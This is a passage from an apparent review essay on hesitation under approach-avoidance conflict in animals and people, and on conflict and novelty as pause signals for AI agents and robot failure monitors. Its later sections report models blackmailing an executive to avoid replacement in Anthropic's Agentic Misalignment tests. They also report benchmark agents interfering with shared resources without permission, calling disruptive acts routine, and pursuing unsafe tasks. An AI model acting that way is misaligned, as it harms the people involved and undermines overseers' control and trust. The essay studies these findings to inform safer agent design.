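For a third group of 22, Bach replaced the predator with "static interference" that could wipe out the tokens while the player moved a lever. Danger and possible loss had the same effects, but the average delay was 501 milliseconds, compared with 576 in the first experiment. He takes the shorter delay as a sign that people adjust their waiting to the setting, although different people played the two versions and the displays looked different. In the fourth experiment, 20 people used a joystick. Danger delayed the start of their movements but did not slow the movements themselves.

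Bach argues that the other two explanations cannot account for these results. Players learned nothing about the predator by waiting, so the delay could not be risk assessment. They could also decide whether to go for the next token before it appeared, so a difficult decision should not have delayed them afterward. They still had to choose between left and right, but waiting longer did not make them more accurate. The spread of their delays also did not look like the result of gradually accumulating evidence.

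The argument against risk assessment is weaker than it looks. Bach's explanation requires players to believe, wrongly, that danger fades after a token appears. Another false belief, that they might spot a warning sign, would also make players wait longer when the danger was greater. The argument against decision time is stronger because of the spread of the delays, but players may not have decided early even when they could have.

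Bach also worked backward from the delays to a belief about danger that would produce them, and got a plausible curve that fell over time. Because he derived the curve from the delays it was meant to explain, it shows only that such a belief could account for them, as he acknowledges.

### Learning to hesitate less

If people wait to reduce danger, they should wait less when waiting increases it. Bach (2016) tested this in *The Cognitive Architecture of Anxiety-Like Behavioral Inhibition* with 38 people in two groups. One group waited for each token in the safe square, and the other waited outside it, where the predator could catch them if they hesitated. The group outside approached about 150 milliseconds sooner. Their average delay fell from 404 milliseconds in the first block of 45 rounds to 358 in the second, while the other group's delay barely changed, from 515 to 507.

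The results suggest that people learn how long to hesitate from what happens to them, since a fixed reflex triggered by the sight of a threat would not change with its consequences. But the groups already differed by 111 milliseconds in the first block, and some of that difference may have come from where players started. Players outside the safe square still waited longer when the predator was more dangerous, even though waiting then did them the most harm. They may have been acting on a reflex that learning only partly overrides, or on a belief they were slow to give up.

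To test whether people believe that rewards bring danger, Bach had 20 other people play the original game and then a safe version in which they won money by pressing a key while the predator was awake. The predator was equally likely to be awake at any time, and Bach told the players that the tokens were irrelevant. They still pressed most often just after a token appeared, as they would if they held this belief. But they had just spent two blocks reacting quickly to tokens, so some of the presses may have been habit. Bach acknowledges that the experiment does not prove that the belief controls hesitation.

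This apparent belief changed slowly. After a block of feedback, the estimated share of key presses unrelated to tokens rose only from 35 to 41 percent. Players have even less chance to correct the belief in the original game, because they would have to approach early, which they expect to be dangerous, to discover that it is no more dangerous than approaching late.

In *Human approach-avoidance conflict behaviour relates to transdiagnostic psychiatric symptom dimensions*, Sporrer, Melinscak and Bach (2026) repeated both tasks online with 1,005 people. Greater danger and larger possible losses again made people approach less often and more slowly. But people with more symptoms of compulsive behavior and intrusive thoughts waited longer, even though their key presses suggested a weaker belief that rewards bring danger. If that belief were the main cause of waiting, they should have waited less.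 Sporrer and colleagues think these people probably took longer to decide. Decision time may therefore explain some of the differences between people, even if it does not explain why the average person waits longer when there is more danger.

### One plan or a separate system

If Bach is right, a pause doesn't have to come from a system that detects conflict. The brain could weigh reward against danger once, choose the best moment to approach, and wait until then. Gray and McNaughton could reply that Bach explains why waiting is useful while they explain how the brain produces it. Natural selection may have favored a hippocampal system that stops behavior during conflict because stopping usually helped. But the system would then need a way to learn when stopping does harm, and Gray and McNaughton say little about this in their account of how it settles a conflict.

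The two explanations also predict different delays. The delay should be longest when approach and avoidance are nearly equal in Gray and McNaughton's theory, while in Bach's it should keep growing with the danger as long as approach is worthwhile. These predictions are hard to test against each other in the game because players seldom approach once avoidance is stronger, so there are few delays to measure.

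It is also unclear whether a half-second delay in a game is the same behavior as a rat stopping in an alley. Bach gave no anxiolytics in these experiments. Rusconi and colleagues report that a single dose of the benzodiazepine lorazepam made players in the earlier predator game adjust less to growing losses, but that game did not isolate the delay before a single approach.

### What information is worth

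A pause to gather information is worthwhile when the chance that the information will change the choice, multiplied by the loss this avoids, is greater than the loss from the delay. Suppose a rat gains 10 by approaching food if no cat is nearby, loses 40 if one is, and gains nothing by staying away. If it pauses, it loses 3 but learns for certain whether a cat is there. Without pausing, it should approach if the chance of a cat is below 20 percent.

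| Chance of a cat | Choice without pausing | Chance that pausing changes it | Loss avoided | Value of information | Does a pause pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Approach | 2% | 40 | 0.8 | No |
| 10% | Approach | 10% | 40 | 4 | Yes |
| 20% | Either | 20% if approaching, 80% if avoiding | 40 or 10 | 8 | Yes |
| 50% | Avoid | 50% | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| 80% | Avoid | 20% | 10 | 2 | No |

If the rat would otherwise stay away, information can keep it from missing the food. Information is most valuable when the chance of a cat is 20 percent, because approach and avoidance are then equally attractive. If the food and the cat mattered only a tenth as much, the information would be worth at most 0.8, too little to justify a pause. An animal therefore has reason to stop during goal conflict, when both goals are strong and nearly equal.

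An animal in conflict does not always benefit from stopping, because more information is of no use if it already knows what each act will bring. Less reliable information also narrows the range of risk in which pausing helps. If sniffing gives the right answer only 80 percent of the time, pausing is worthwhile when the chance of a cat is between about 15 and 31 percent. With perfect information, the range is 7.5 to 70 percent.

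Lloyd and Dayan (2018), in *Interrupting behaviour*, found a similar pattern in a simulation where delay could also be dangerous. A foraging rat could feed, stop to assess whether a predator had arrived, or escape. If a predator was there, the rat had a 10 percent chance of being captured in each unit of time, a loss equal to 100 units of feeding. The best policy was to feed when a predator was unlikely, to escape when one was more likely than not, and to assess in between. Increasing the penalty for each new decision widened the range of probabilities in which the rat should escape.

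The simulation also shows why an animal might need a way to interrupt itself. When each decision carried a small penalty, a rat that could not interrupt itself had to keep its feeding bouts short to react to a predator. With an interrupt, it could plan long bouts and reconsider only when it had reason to. The interrupt in this simulation responds to the estimated chance of a predator, not to conflict between goals.

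### When pausing fails

A cautious animal may never get the information it is waiting for. *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* (Shen and Dayan, 2025) models an experiment by Akiti and colleagues in which 26 mice met a harmless new object in a familiar arena. All the mice began with short, cautious visits, keeping their noses toward the object and their tails behind them. Most later approached more confidently, but nine never did.

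In the model, a mouse believes that the longer it stays, the more likely a predator is to detect it. Short visits teach it little about whether long ones are safe, so a mouse that expects long visits to be dangerous keeps its visits short and goes on expecting danger. Shen and Dayan call this self-censoring. They could not tell whether the timid mice expected more danger or gave more weight to the worst outcomes. Their model predicts that even these mice would eventually become confident, but the experiment was too short to test this.

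Pausing also fails when each extra moment adds danger, as it did for Bach's players outside the safe square. Rands (2017), in *Leaving safety to visit a feeding site*, calculated the best way for an animal to cross open ground between a refuge and food under 50,000 sets of conditions. The animal should usually travel at full speed in both directions when predators were likely to appear, but it could often do better by stopping partway when they were less likely. Stopping gave it no information but kept it close enough to the food to return when its energy ran low. An animal may therefore pause in the open for reasons unrelated to conflict or information. Rands notes that there is little field evidence on how animals make these trips.

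Stopping has drawbacks even when it keeps an animal safe. *Sea anemones modify their hiding time based on their commensal damselfish* (2016) describes a standard model in which prey that leave a refuge too soon may meet the predator, while those that stay too long lose chances to feed. *Intraindividual variability in behavior shapes fitness landscapes* (2020) presents a model in which longer hiding improves survival but reduces reproduction, especially when resources are scarce. Freezing can also prevent a better defense. *Approach-Avoidance Decisions Under Threat* (2021) reports that some animals never learn to escape a threat by acting and may keep freezing whenever a warning signal appears.

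*Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety* (2023) describes a similar loss in people with anxiety disorders, who may give up important things in life to avoid possible threats. Worry can interfere with daily activities in generalized anxiety disorder, and Bach suggests several possible causes: implausible beliefs about how closely danger follows reward, poor reasoning from plausible beliefs, a failure to learn from the consequences of hesitating, or a fault in how the brain carries out the pause. These possibilities are still untested. If McNaughton and Corr are right that worry often adds no new information, each further round takes time without improving the decision, and rumination can continue for as long as the conflict does.

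Hesitation in laboratory tasks has not proved a good measure of this problem. In 2015, Bach found that trait anxiety predicted how strongly danger and possible loss affected how long players hesitated. But in a much larger sample, Sporrer and colleagues found no reliable link between behavior and a combined measure of anxiety and depression. They suggest that how people seek information in longer foraging tasks may be more closely related to anxiety symptoms.

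## Conflict and novelty as pause signals for artificial agents

A robot or software agent can also face an action that is both useful and dangerous, and it can make irreversible mistakes. Engineers who want an agent to pause before making one usually have it watch for unfamiliar inputs. Gray and McNaughton's theory suggests watching for conflict between objectives instead. The evidence in animals favors conflict over raw novelty, but conflict may not be the better signal for an artificial agent, which may have none of the knowledge of danger that a rat inherits.

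### Two triggers

Suppose an agent has a world model, a learned model that predicts the result of each possible action. A *novelty trigger* makes the agent pause when these predictions are unreliable. Designers can measure unreliability by prediction error, which is the gap between the predicted and actual results, or by disagreement among several models trained on the same data, which tend to disagree more in unfamiliar situations. The agent can measure disagreement before it acts but prediction error only afterward, which is too late if the first action causes harm. In the example below, novelty runs from 0 to 1, and the agent pauses when it exceeds 0.5.

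A *conflict trigger* uses the content of the predictions. Let *B* be the expected benefit of an action and *H* its expected harm, measured on the same scale. The agent pauses when both are at least 3 and

|*B* − *H*| / (*B* + *H*) ≤ 0.2

These conditions correspond to Gray and McNaughton's requirements that both goals be strong and that neither clearly outweigh the other. With a limit of 0.2, the agent pauses only if the harm is between two-thirds of the benefit and one and a half times the benefit. Otherwise it acts if the benefit is greater and refrains if the harm is greater. The numbers and rules are illustrative, as are these four cases:

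| Situation | Novelty | *B* | *H* | Novelty trigger | Conflict trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New and harmless | 0.9 | 6 | 0.5 | Pause | Act |
| Familiar and conflicted | 0.1 | 8 | 7 | Act | Pause |
| New and conflicted | 0.9 | 6 | 5 | Pause | Pause |
| New, with a harm the agent does not represent | 0.9 | 8 | 0 | Pause | Act |

In the first case, a software agent might read a file in a format it has never seen. In the second, it might delete old backups, as it often does, to make room for an urgent job. In the third, it might move customer records with a new tool that is fast but may lose some of them. In the fourth, it might run an unfamiliar command that looks useful but will erase a disk, an outcome its world model does not predict.

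The conflict trigger does better with the file and the backups, and the two triggers give the same result for the customer records. The conflict trigger fails with the unfamiliar command. Small changes to its thresholds would not help, because an expected harm of 0 leaves nothing for the benefit to conflict with.

### Treating novelty as a possible harm

In the revised theory, an unfamiliar place can stop a rat because it might be dangerous. A designer could copy this by adding 8 times the novelty score to *H* before applying the conflict trigger:

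| Situation | *B* | *H* before | *H* after | Relative gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New and harmless | 6 | 0.5 | 7.7 | 0.12 | Pause |
| Familiar and conflicted | 8 | 7 | 7.8 | 0.01 | Pause |
| New and conflicted | 6 | 5 | 12.2 | 0.34 | Refrain without pausing |
| New, with a harm the agent does not represent | 8 | 0 | 7.2 | 0.05 | Pause |

The agent now pauses before running the dangerous command, but also before reading the harmless file. There is also a new problem with the customer records, where harm now outweighs benefit so clearly that the agent gives up the job without asking anyone, although both triggers had signaled a pause.

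A different weight would not fix this. The agent pauses before the dangerous command only if the weight is between about 5.9 and 13.3, and it reads the file without pausing only if the weight is below about 3.9. In both cases the situation is new, the action looks useful, and the model predicts little or no harm, so the agent has almost no information that separates them. Adding novelty to *H* protects the agent against harms it cannot predict but brings back the false alarms that the conflict trigger avoided. To get both cases right, the agent needs more information, such as which kinds of novelty have led to harm before.

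Designers could also keep the two signals separate. An agent that paused on either signal would pause in all four cases, while one that required both would pause only over the customer records.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, measured a similar trade-off in robots that had learned tasks such as stacking blocks and folding a rope from human demonstrations. They used two warning signs, a run of unfamiliar observations and indecision. To measure indecision, they sampled many possible next movements and measured how widely these scattered. Across five tasks, an alarm that required both signs caught 91 percent of failures and stayed silent in 65 percent of successful runs. An alarm that required only one sign caught every failure but stayed silent in only 5 percent of successful runs. With a stricter threshold, the alarm that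 required both stayed silent in 84 percent of successful runs but caught only 72 percent of failures.

A robot can waver between two ways of gripping a block without having any reason to leave the block alone, so this kind of indecision is not goal conflict. The experiment shows the drawbacks of combining signals, but it doesn't test conflict as a trigger for pausing.

### Disagreement is not conflict

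Several methods that sound like conflict detection respond to something else. *Inverse reward design*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, responds to uncertainty about what a robot's designers wanted. The robot treats the reward they wrote as evidence of their wishes, not a complete statement of them. If the designers never thought about lava, for example, many guesses about their wishes fit the written reward equally well but give lava different values. A robot that plans cautiously across all these guesses will avoid the lava.

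The guesses differ about a single objective, so there is no conflict between objectives. If the designers told the robot what they thought of lava, the differences would disappear. The agent with the backups already knows that people want both the free space and the old files, but it is still in conflict. Inverse reward design is closer to a novelty trigger. It could help with a harm the agent does not predict, because the guesses can differ even if none of the agent's experience involved harm.

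*Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) examines agents that find evidence contradicting what they learned in training. This differs from a conflict between goals, because the agent has two competing answers but is pursuing a single goal.

### The argument for a conflict trigger

The argument for preferring conflict to novelty as a pause signal has four premises: novelty is common and mostly harmless, serious harm can occur in familiar settings, an agent can compute conflict, and a pause leads to useful information or human advice. Each premise has supporting evidence and faces an objection.

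### Novelty is common and mostly harmless

Prediction error is a poor guide to what matters, because it stays high for random noise. In the 2010s, some researchers rewarded agents for prediction error to make them explore, and the agents could get stuck watching noise. An agent that paused whenever prediction error was high could get stuck in the same way. Disagreement among several models is less vulnerable as a pause signal, because with enough data the models' predictions converge, even though the noise remains unpredictable.

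In three simulated tasks, Römer and colleagues' robots succeeded in 89, 60 and 40 percent of familiar runs, compared with 57, 36 and 29 percent of runs with unfamiliar objects or positions. Novelty made failure more likely, but many unfamiliar runs still succeeded. The researchers chose the unfamiliar objects and positions to cause failures, so harmless novelty is probably more common in ordinary use.

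If few new situations are harmful, even a good detector will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 out of every 1,000 new situations are harmful and a detector is as accurate as Römer and colleagues' combined alarm. It will catch about 9 of the 10 and raise about 350 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 40 will be justified. People who have to answer these alarms may soon stop reading them.

However, designers can train a detector to ignore some harmless novelty. In *CheckVLA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for simulated kitchen robots that compares what the robot observes with what a world model predicted from its planned movements. They tested the monitor on harmless changes, such as a jittering camera or a different background. In 97 percent of these runs, the robot would have succeeded without intervention. A monitor trained without examples of harmless change intervened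 needlessly in 14.8 percent of the runs. Training with such examples cut this to 6.5 percent, although the test included at least two kinds of change that the training did not. The share of real problems that the monitor caught in time fell only from 79.0 to 77.9 percent.

The monitor also relied on the robot's planned movements. When Liu and colleagues removed them from its predictions, it caught only 48.6 percent of problems in time at the same target rate of false alarms. Much of what seems novel in camera images is the expected effect of the robot's own actions, so a crude measure of novelty makes this premise look stronger than it is.

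Novelty can also justify a pause even when it is nearly always harmless, if the rare harm is severe enough. The best theoretical case for a novelty trigger starts from permanent harms. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes an agent with two possible actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to tell which is which. It cannot learn by trial and error because it can never recover from a mistake.

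Plaut and colleagues therefore let the agent ask a mentor, who shows what they would do. At each step, the agent works out which action it would choose on its own and finds the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor recommended that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor and copies them. Otherwise it takes the action it chose. Plaut and colleagues prove that, over time, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's and the share of steps on which it asks approaches zero. The proof assumes that the mentor's choice in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, and that the agent can measure similarity.

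The agent never has to predict harm, so it would ask about the unfamiliar command that erases a disk. The method's weakness is the number of questions. The upper limit on questions grows with the number of steps raised to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, the limit over a million steps is about 32,000 questions with one dimension and about 530,000 with ten. An agent that works in a complicated world may need a mentor who is almost always available.

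### Serious harm can occur in familiar settings

In three simulated tasks, Römer and colleagues' robots failed in 11, 40 and 60 percent of runs under familiar conditions, so familiarity did not guarantee success. But the robots were already imperfect at these tasks, and dropping a block is not serious harm.

Liu and colleagues found that 48.4 percent of failures occurred when the robot was confident about its planned movements but the monitor's risk score was high. A rule that stopped the robot only when it was unsure would have missed them. However, the monitor detected these risks through prediction error, so this result supports a better measure of surprise more than a measure of conflict.

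Software agents take risky actions during routine work. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined about a million actions by agents that customers had built on the company's Claude models. Of these actions, 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Sending email is not new to such an agent, so a novelty trigger would seldom stop it. However, irreversible actions are not necessarily harmful, and Claude itself classified the actions.

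Plaut and colleagues' method suggests an objection to this premise. If the agent has already asked about a similar situation, it knows what the mentor would do, so it doesn't need to ask again just because benefit and harm are balanced. The conflict trigger defined above has no memory, so it would stop the agent at the backups every time, even after a person had given the same answer a hundred times. A designer could fix this by adjusting *B* or *H* after each answer, much as Gray and McNaughton think settling a conflict changes an animal's associations with its goals.

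The objection also depends on what the agent counts as similar. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, measuring 3 and 3.1 millimeters. If the risk of cancer rose abruptly above 3 millimeters, an agent that judged similarity by size alone would treat the larger spot as familiar and apply the wrong advice. A conflict trigger could catch this mistake only if the agent's estimate of harm also rose above 3 millimeters.

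### An agent can compute conflict

The formula for conflict is simple, but it needs separate estimates of benefit and harm. Many reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards, combine the two into a single number, so they can't distinguish a benefit of 8 with a harm of 7 from a benefit of 1 with no harm. Researchers have built several agents with something like fear or anxiety, and three of them show how much behavior this approach can produce without a conflict detector.

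Girard, Filliat and colleagues, in *Integration of navigation and action selection functionalities in a computational model*, simulated a rat that had to find energy to survive. A dangerous area blocked the shorter of two routes. The program calculated how strongly each direction led toward energy and subtracted how strongly it led toward danger, weighted by a fixed level of fear. The simulated rat tended to take the longer route when its energy store was half full, and the shorter, dangerous one when the store was nine-tenths empty. The program balances approach against avoidance as Miller described, but has no special response when the two are nearly equal. It also has a kind of novelty signal, in that the rat's drive to return to places it knows grows stronger as it becomes more disoriented in unmapped territory.

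Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, built an agent that learns fear from examples, as a young animal learns it from a parent. The agent stores short sequences of images that show what to avoid. It receives a penalty when its surroundings resemble a stored sequence, so it can learn to avoid fatal places without dying first. Sanchez and colleagues varied the threshold for activating this fear and compared the resulting range of behavior to generalized anxiety disorder. In Gray and McNaughton's terms, the mechanism is closer to the fight-flight-freeze system (FFFS), because it responds to resemblance to a danger rather than to a competing goal.

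Prasad (2027), in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used a test much closer to approach-avoidance conflict. The agent chose between a valuable goal at the end of a corridor lined with lava and a goal worth 15 percent as much on an open route. Prasad modeled anxiety as a penalty that grew with the share of threats in view. Agents without the penalty chose the risky goal 73 percent of the time, and that rate fell to zero as the penalty increased. The avoidance largely disappeared when Prasad scrambled the penalty so that it no longer matched the threats. Removing the penalty after training did not cure the avoidance, but gradual exposure to the threat did.

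Prasad's agent also calculates how evenly it spreads probability over its possible actions. An even spread could indicate indecision, but the anxiety setting does not make the agent pause when it is undecided. The setting subtracts a penalty from the reward, so the agent learns to stay away. In the same experiments, a comparison agent rewarded for novelty chose the risky goal every time, and it completed its task in only 6 percent of runs in another world with lava. Novelty can therefore lead an agent toward danger or away from it, depending on how the designer uses the signal.

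None of these three agents implements a conflict detector. A designer could add one by training separate estimates of benefit and harm, but the trigger would be only as reliable as those estimates. This is a particular problem for agents built on language models, which can describe the same action in several ways. *ClashBench* (2026) tests what such agents do when their task needs a resource that something else is already using. Some described disruptive actions as routine or reversible. If *H* came from the agent's own description, such wording could lower it below 3 and prevent a pause. It would be harder for the agent to lower an estimate of harm from a separate model.

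### Does conflict make language models hesitate?

Language models can often recognize a conflict, even without a formula. In *ClashBench*, agents explicitly recognized a conflict over a resource in 64.7 percent of runs under the default conditions. Many of them still interfered with the existing use of the resource. Some told the user about the conflict but carried on without waiting for permission.

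In Gray and McNaughton's theory, one system both recognizes conflict and stops behavior, but these agents can recognize a conflict without stopping. The software around the model also affects what the agent does. *ClashBench* compared the same models on the same tasks in two coding programs, Claude Code and OpenCode, and found that in 17.9 percent of the comparisons the agent acted unilaterally in one program but not the other. This suggests that designers could use the surrounding software to make an agent stop when it recognizes a conflict, for instance by blocking its next action until a person has answered.

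Anthropic's 2025 *Agentic Misalignment* experiments were a harsher test. They gave 16 models from several developers access to email at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model read that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Many models threatened to expose the affair, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 percent of runs of one version. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then blackmailed the executive anyway.

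If awareness of a conflict were enough to make a model pause, these models would have stopped. But it is unclear whether they were in goal conflict in Gray and McNaughton's sense. A model can write that an act is wrong without that judgment much affecting its choice. One goal then dominates, and the theory predicts no hesitation. The scenario also left the models few good alternatives, and they are now more than a year old.

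*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) defines the conflict in such experiments more exactly. It pairs an assigned goal with a harmful action that the model must take to preserve the goal, and presents this conflict in formats ranging from a few lines of text to a simulated inbox. The model either takes the action or refuses and loses the goal. This design separates the conflict from the story around it, but it does not count pausing as a separate outcome. To test for hesitation, an experimenter would need to add a third option, such as asking a person, and vary the importance of the goal and the severity of the harm independently. If conflict triggers pausing, the model should ask most often when the two are nearly balanced.

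*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes an experiment closer to Miller's alley, in which simulated agents were told to fetch treasure that lay beyond a lethal zone of poison. GPT-4o agents often stopped at the edge or turned back, while Gemini and Claude agents mostly kept going. The behavior at the edge looks like a conflict, but an agent can also stop partway if avoidance is simply subtracted from approach. The difference between models shows at least that a danger in the way of a goal doesn't reliably make a language model hesitate.

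Other tests found the same tendency to press on. *Just Do It!?* (2025) gave nine leading models 90 computer tasks and found that they often pursued their instructions whether or not these were safe or feasible. Smaller models looked safer only because they were less able to carry out the tasks. Prompts that told the models to consider the context or reflect before acting helped a little. Similarly, the agents in *Accurate but Not Humble* usually came across conflicting facts early in a task but did not consistently follow them up.

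### A pause leads to useful information or human advice

An agent can get advice during a pause only if it asks, and many agents seldom do. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models 100 sessions each on office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did ask, their first question came on average 43 and 50 percent of the way through the task, respectively, too late to prevent an irreversible mistake made earlier.

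Newer models also ask rarely in some settings. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who often leave requirements unsaid. On tasks that involved finding information, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0 percent) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8 percent) asked a question in more than 5 percent of cases. On tasks that involved taking an action, agents asked in 78 percent of cases when the user had requested a review first, but in only 16 percent when the user had told them to act. Whether they paused depended largely on whether they were told to, which suggests that a direct rule may work where the agent's own judgment does not.

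Coding agents appear to adjust more to the task. Anthropic found that Claude Code, its coding agent, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. More complex tasks probably contain more novelty and more conflict, so this doesn't show which of them caused the questions. The reasons for stopping give a better idea:

| Reason Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
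|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval or confirmation before acting | 11% |

A choice between approaches is usually between ways of reaching one goal, like a rat's choice of paw. Requests for approval are the most likely to involve goal conflict, but they account for only about a ninth of the stops. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may influence when it stops.

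*iPrefBench* (2026) tested agents that operate a phone and found that they often failed to recognize when they needed to ask a question. Nearly all the questions they did ask were well phrased, so poor wording does not seem to be the obstacle. Good phrasing doesn't ensure that a question is useful, though. Of the 609 questions that agents asked in *PersonaCUABench*, only 24 percent concerned a requirement the user had left out. Another 53 percent concerned something the user had already said, and the rest were unrelated to any requirement.

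The answers can also mislead the agent. In *PersonaCUABench*, 9 percent of the simulated users' answers contradicted the task, and agents that received such an answer averaged 0.14, compared with 0.29 for the others. In one case, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data for 2024, and all four attempts failed. Plaut and colleagues' proof avoids this problem by measuring the agent against its mentor, so a careless mentor would set a low standard.

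Simply telling agents to be more cautious can reduce how many problems they answer correctly. *Accurate but Not Humble* prompted agents to be more alert to conflicting evidence. In most combinations of agent and test, the agent then referred more problems to a person but gave fewer correct answers. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be.

A robot in motion often can't pause. Liu and colleagues' robot keeps following its old plan for about three-tenths of a second while it computes a new one, so the alarm has to come early enough for the new plan to make a difference. In a test with naturally occurring failures, the monitor raised a timely alarm for 70.4 percent of them, but replanning in response rescued only 21.6 percent and spoiled 2.7 percent of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded. Replanning at regular intervals rescued fewer failures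 (12.3 percent) and spoiled more successes (4.6 percent).
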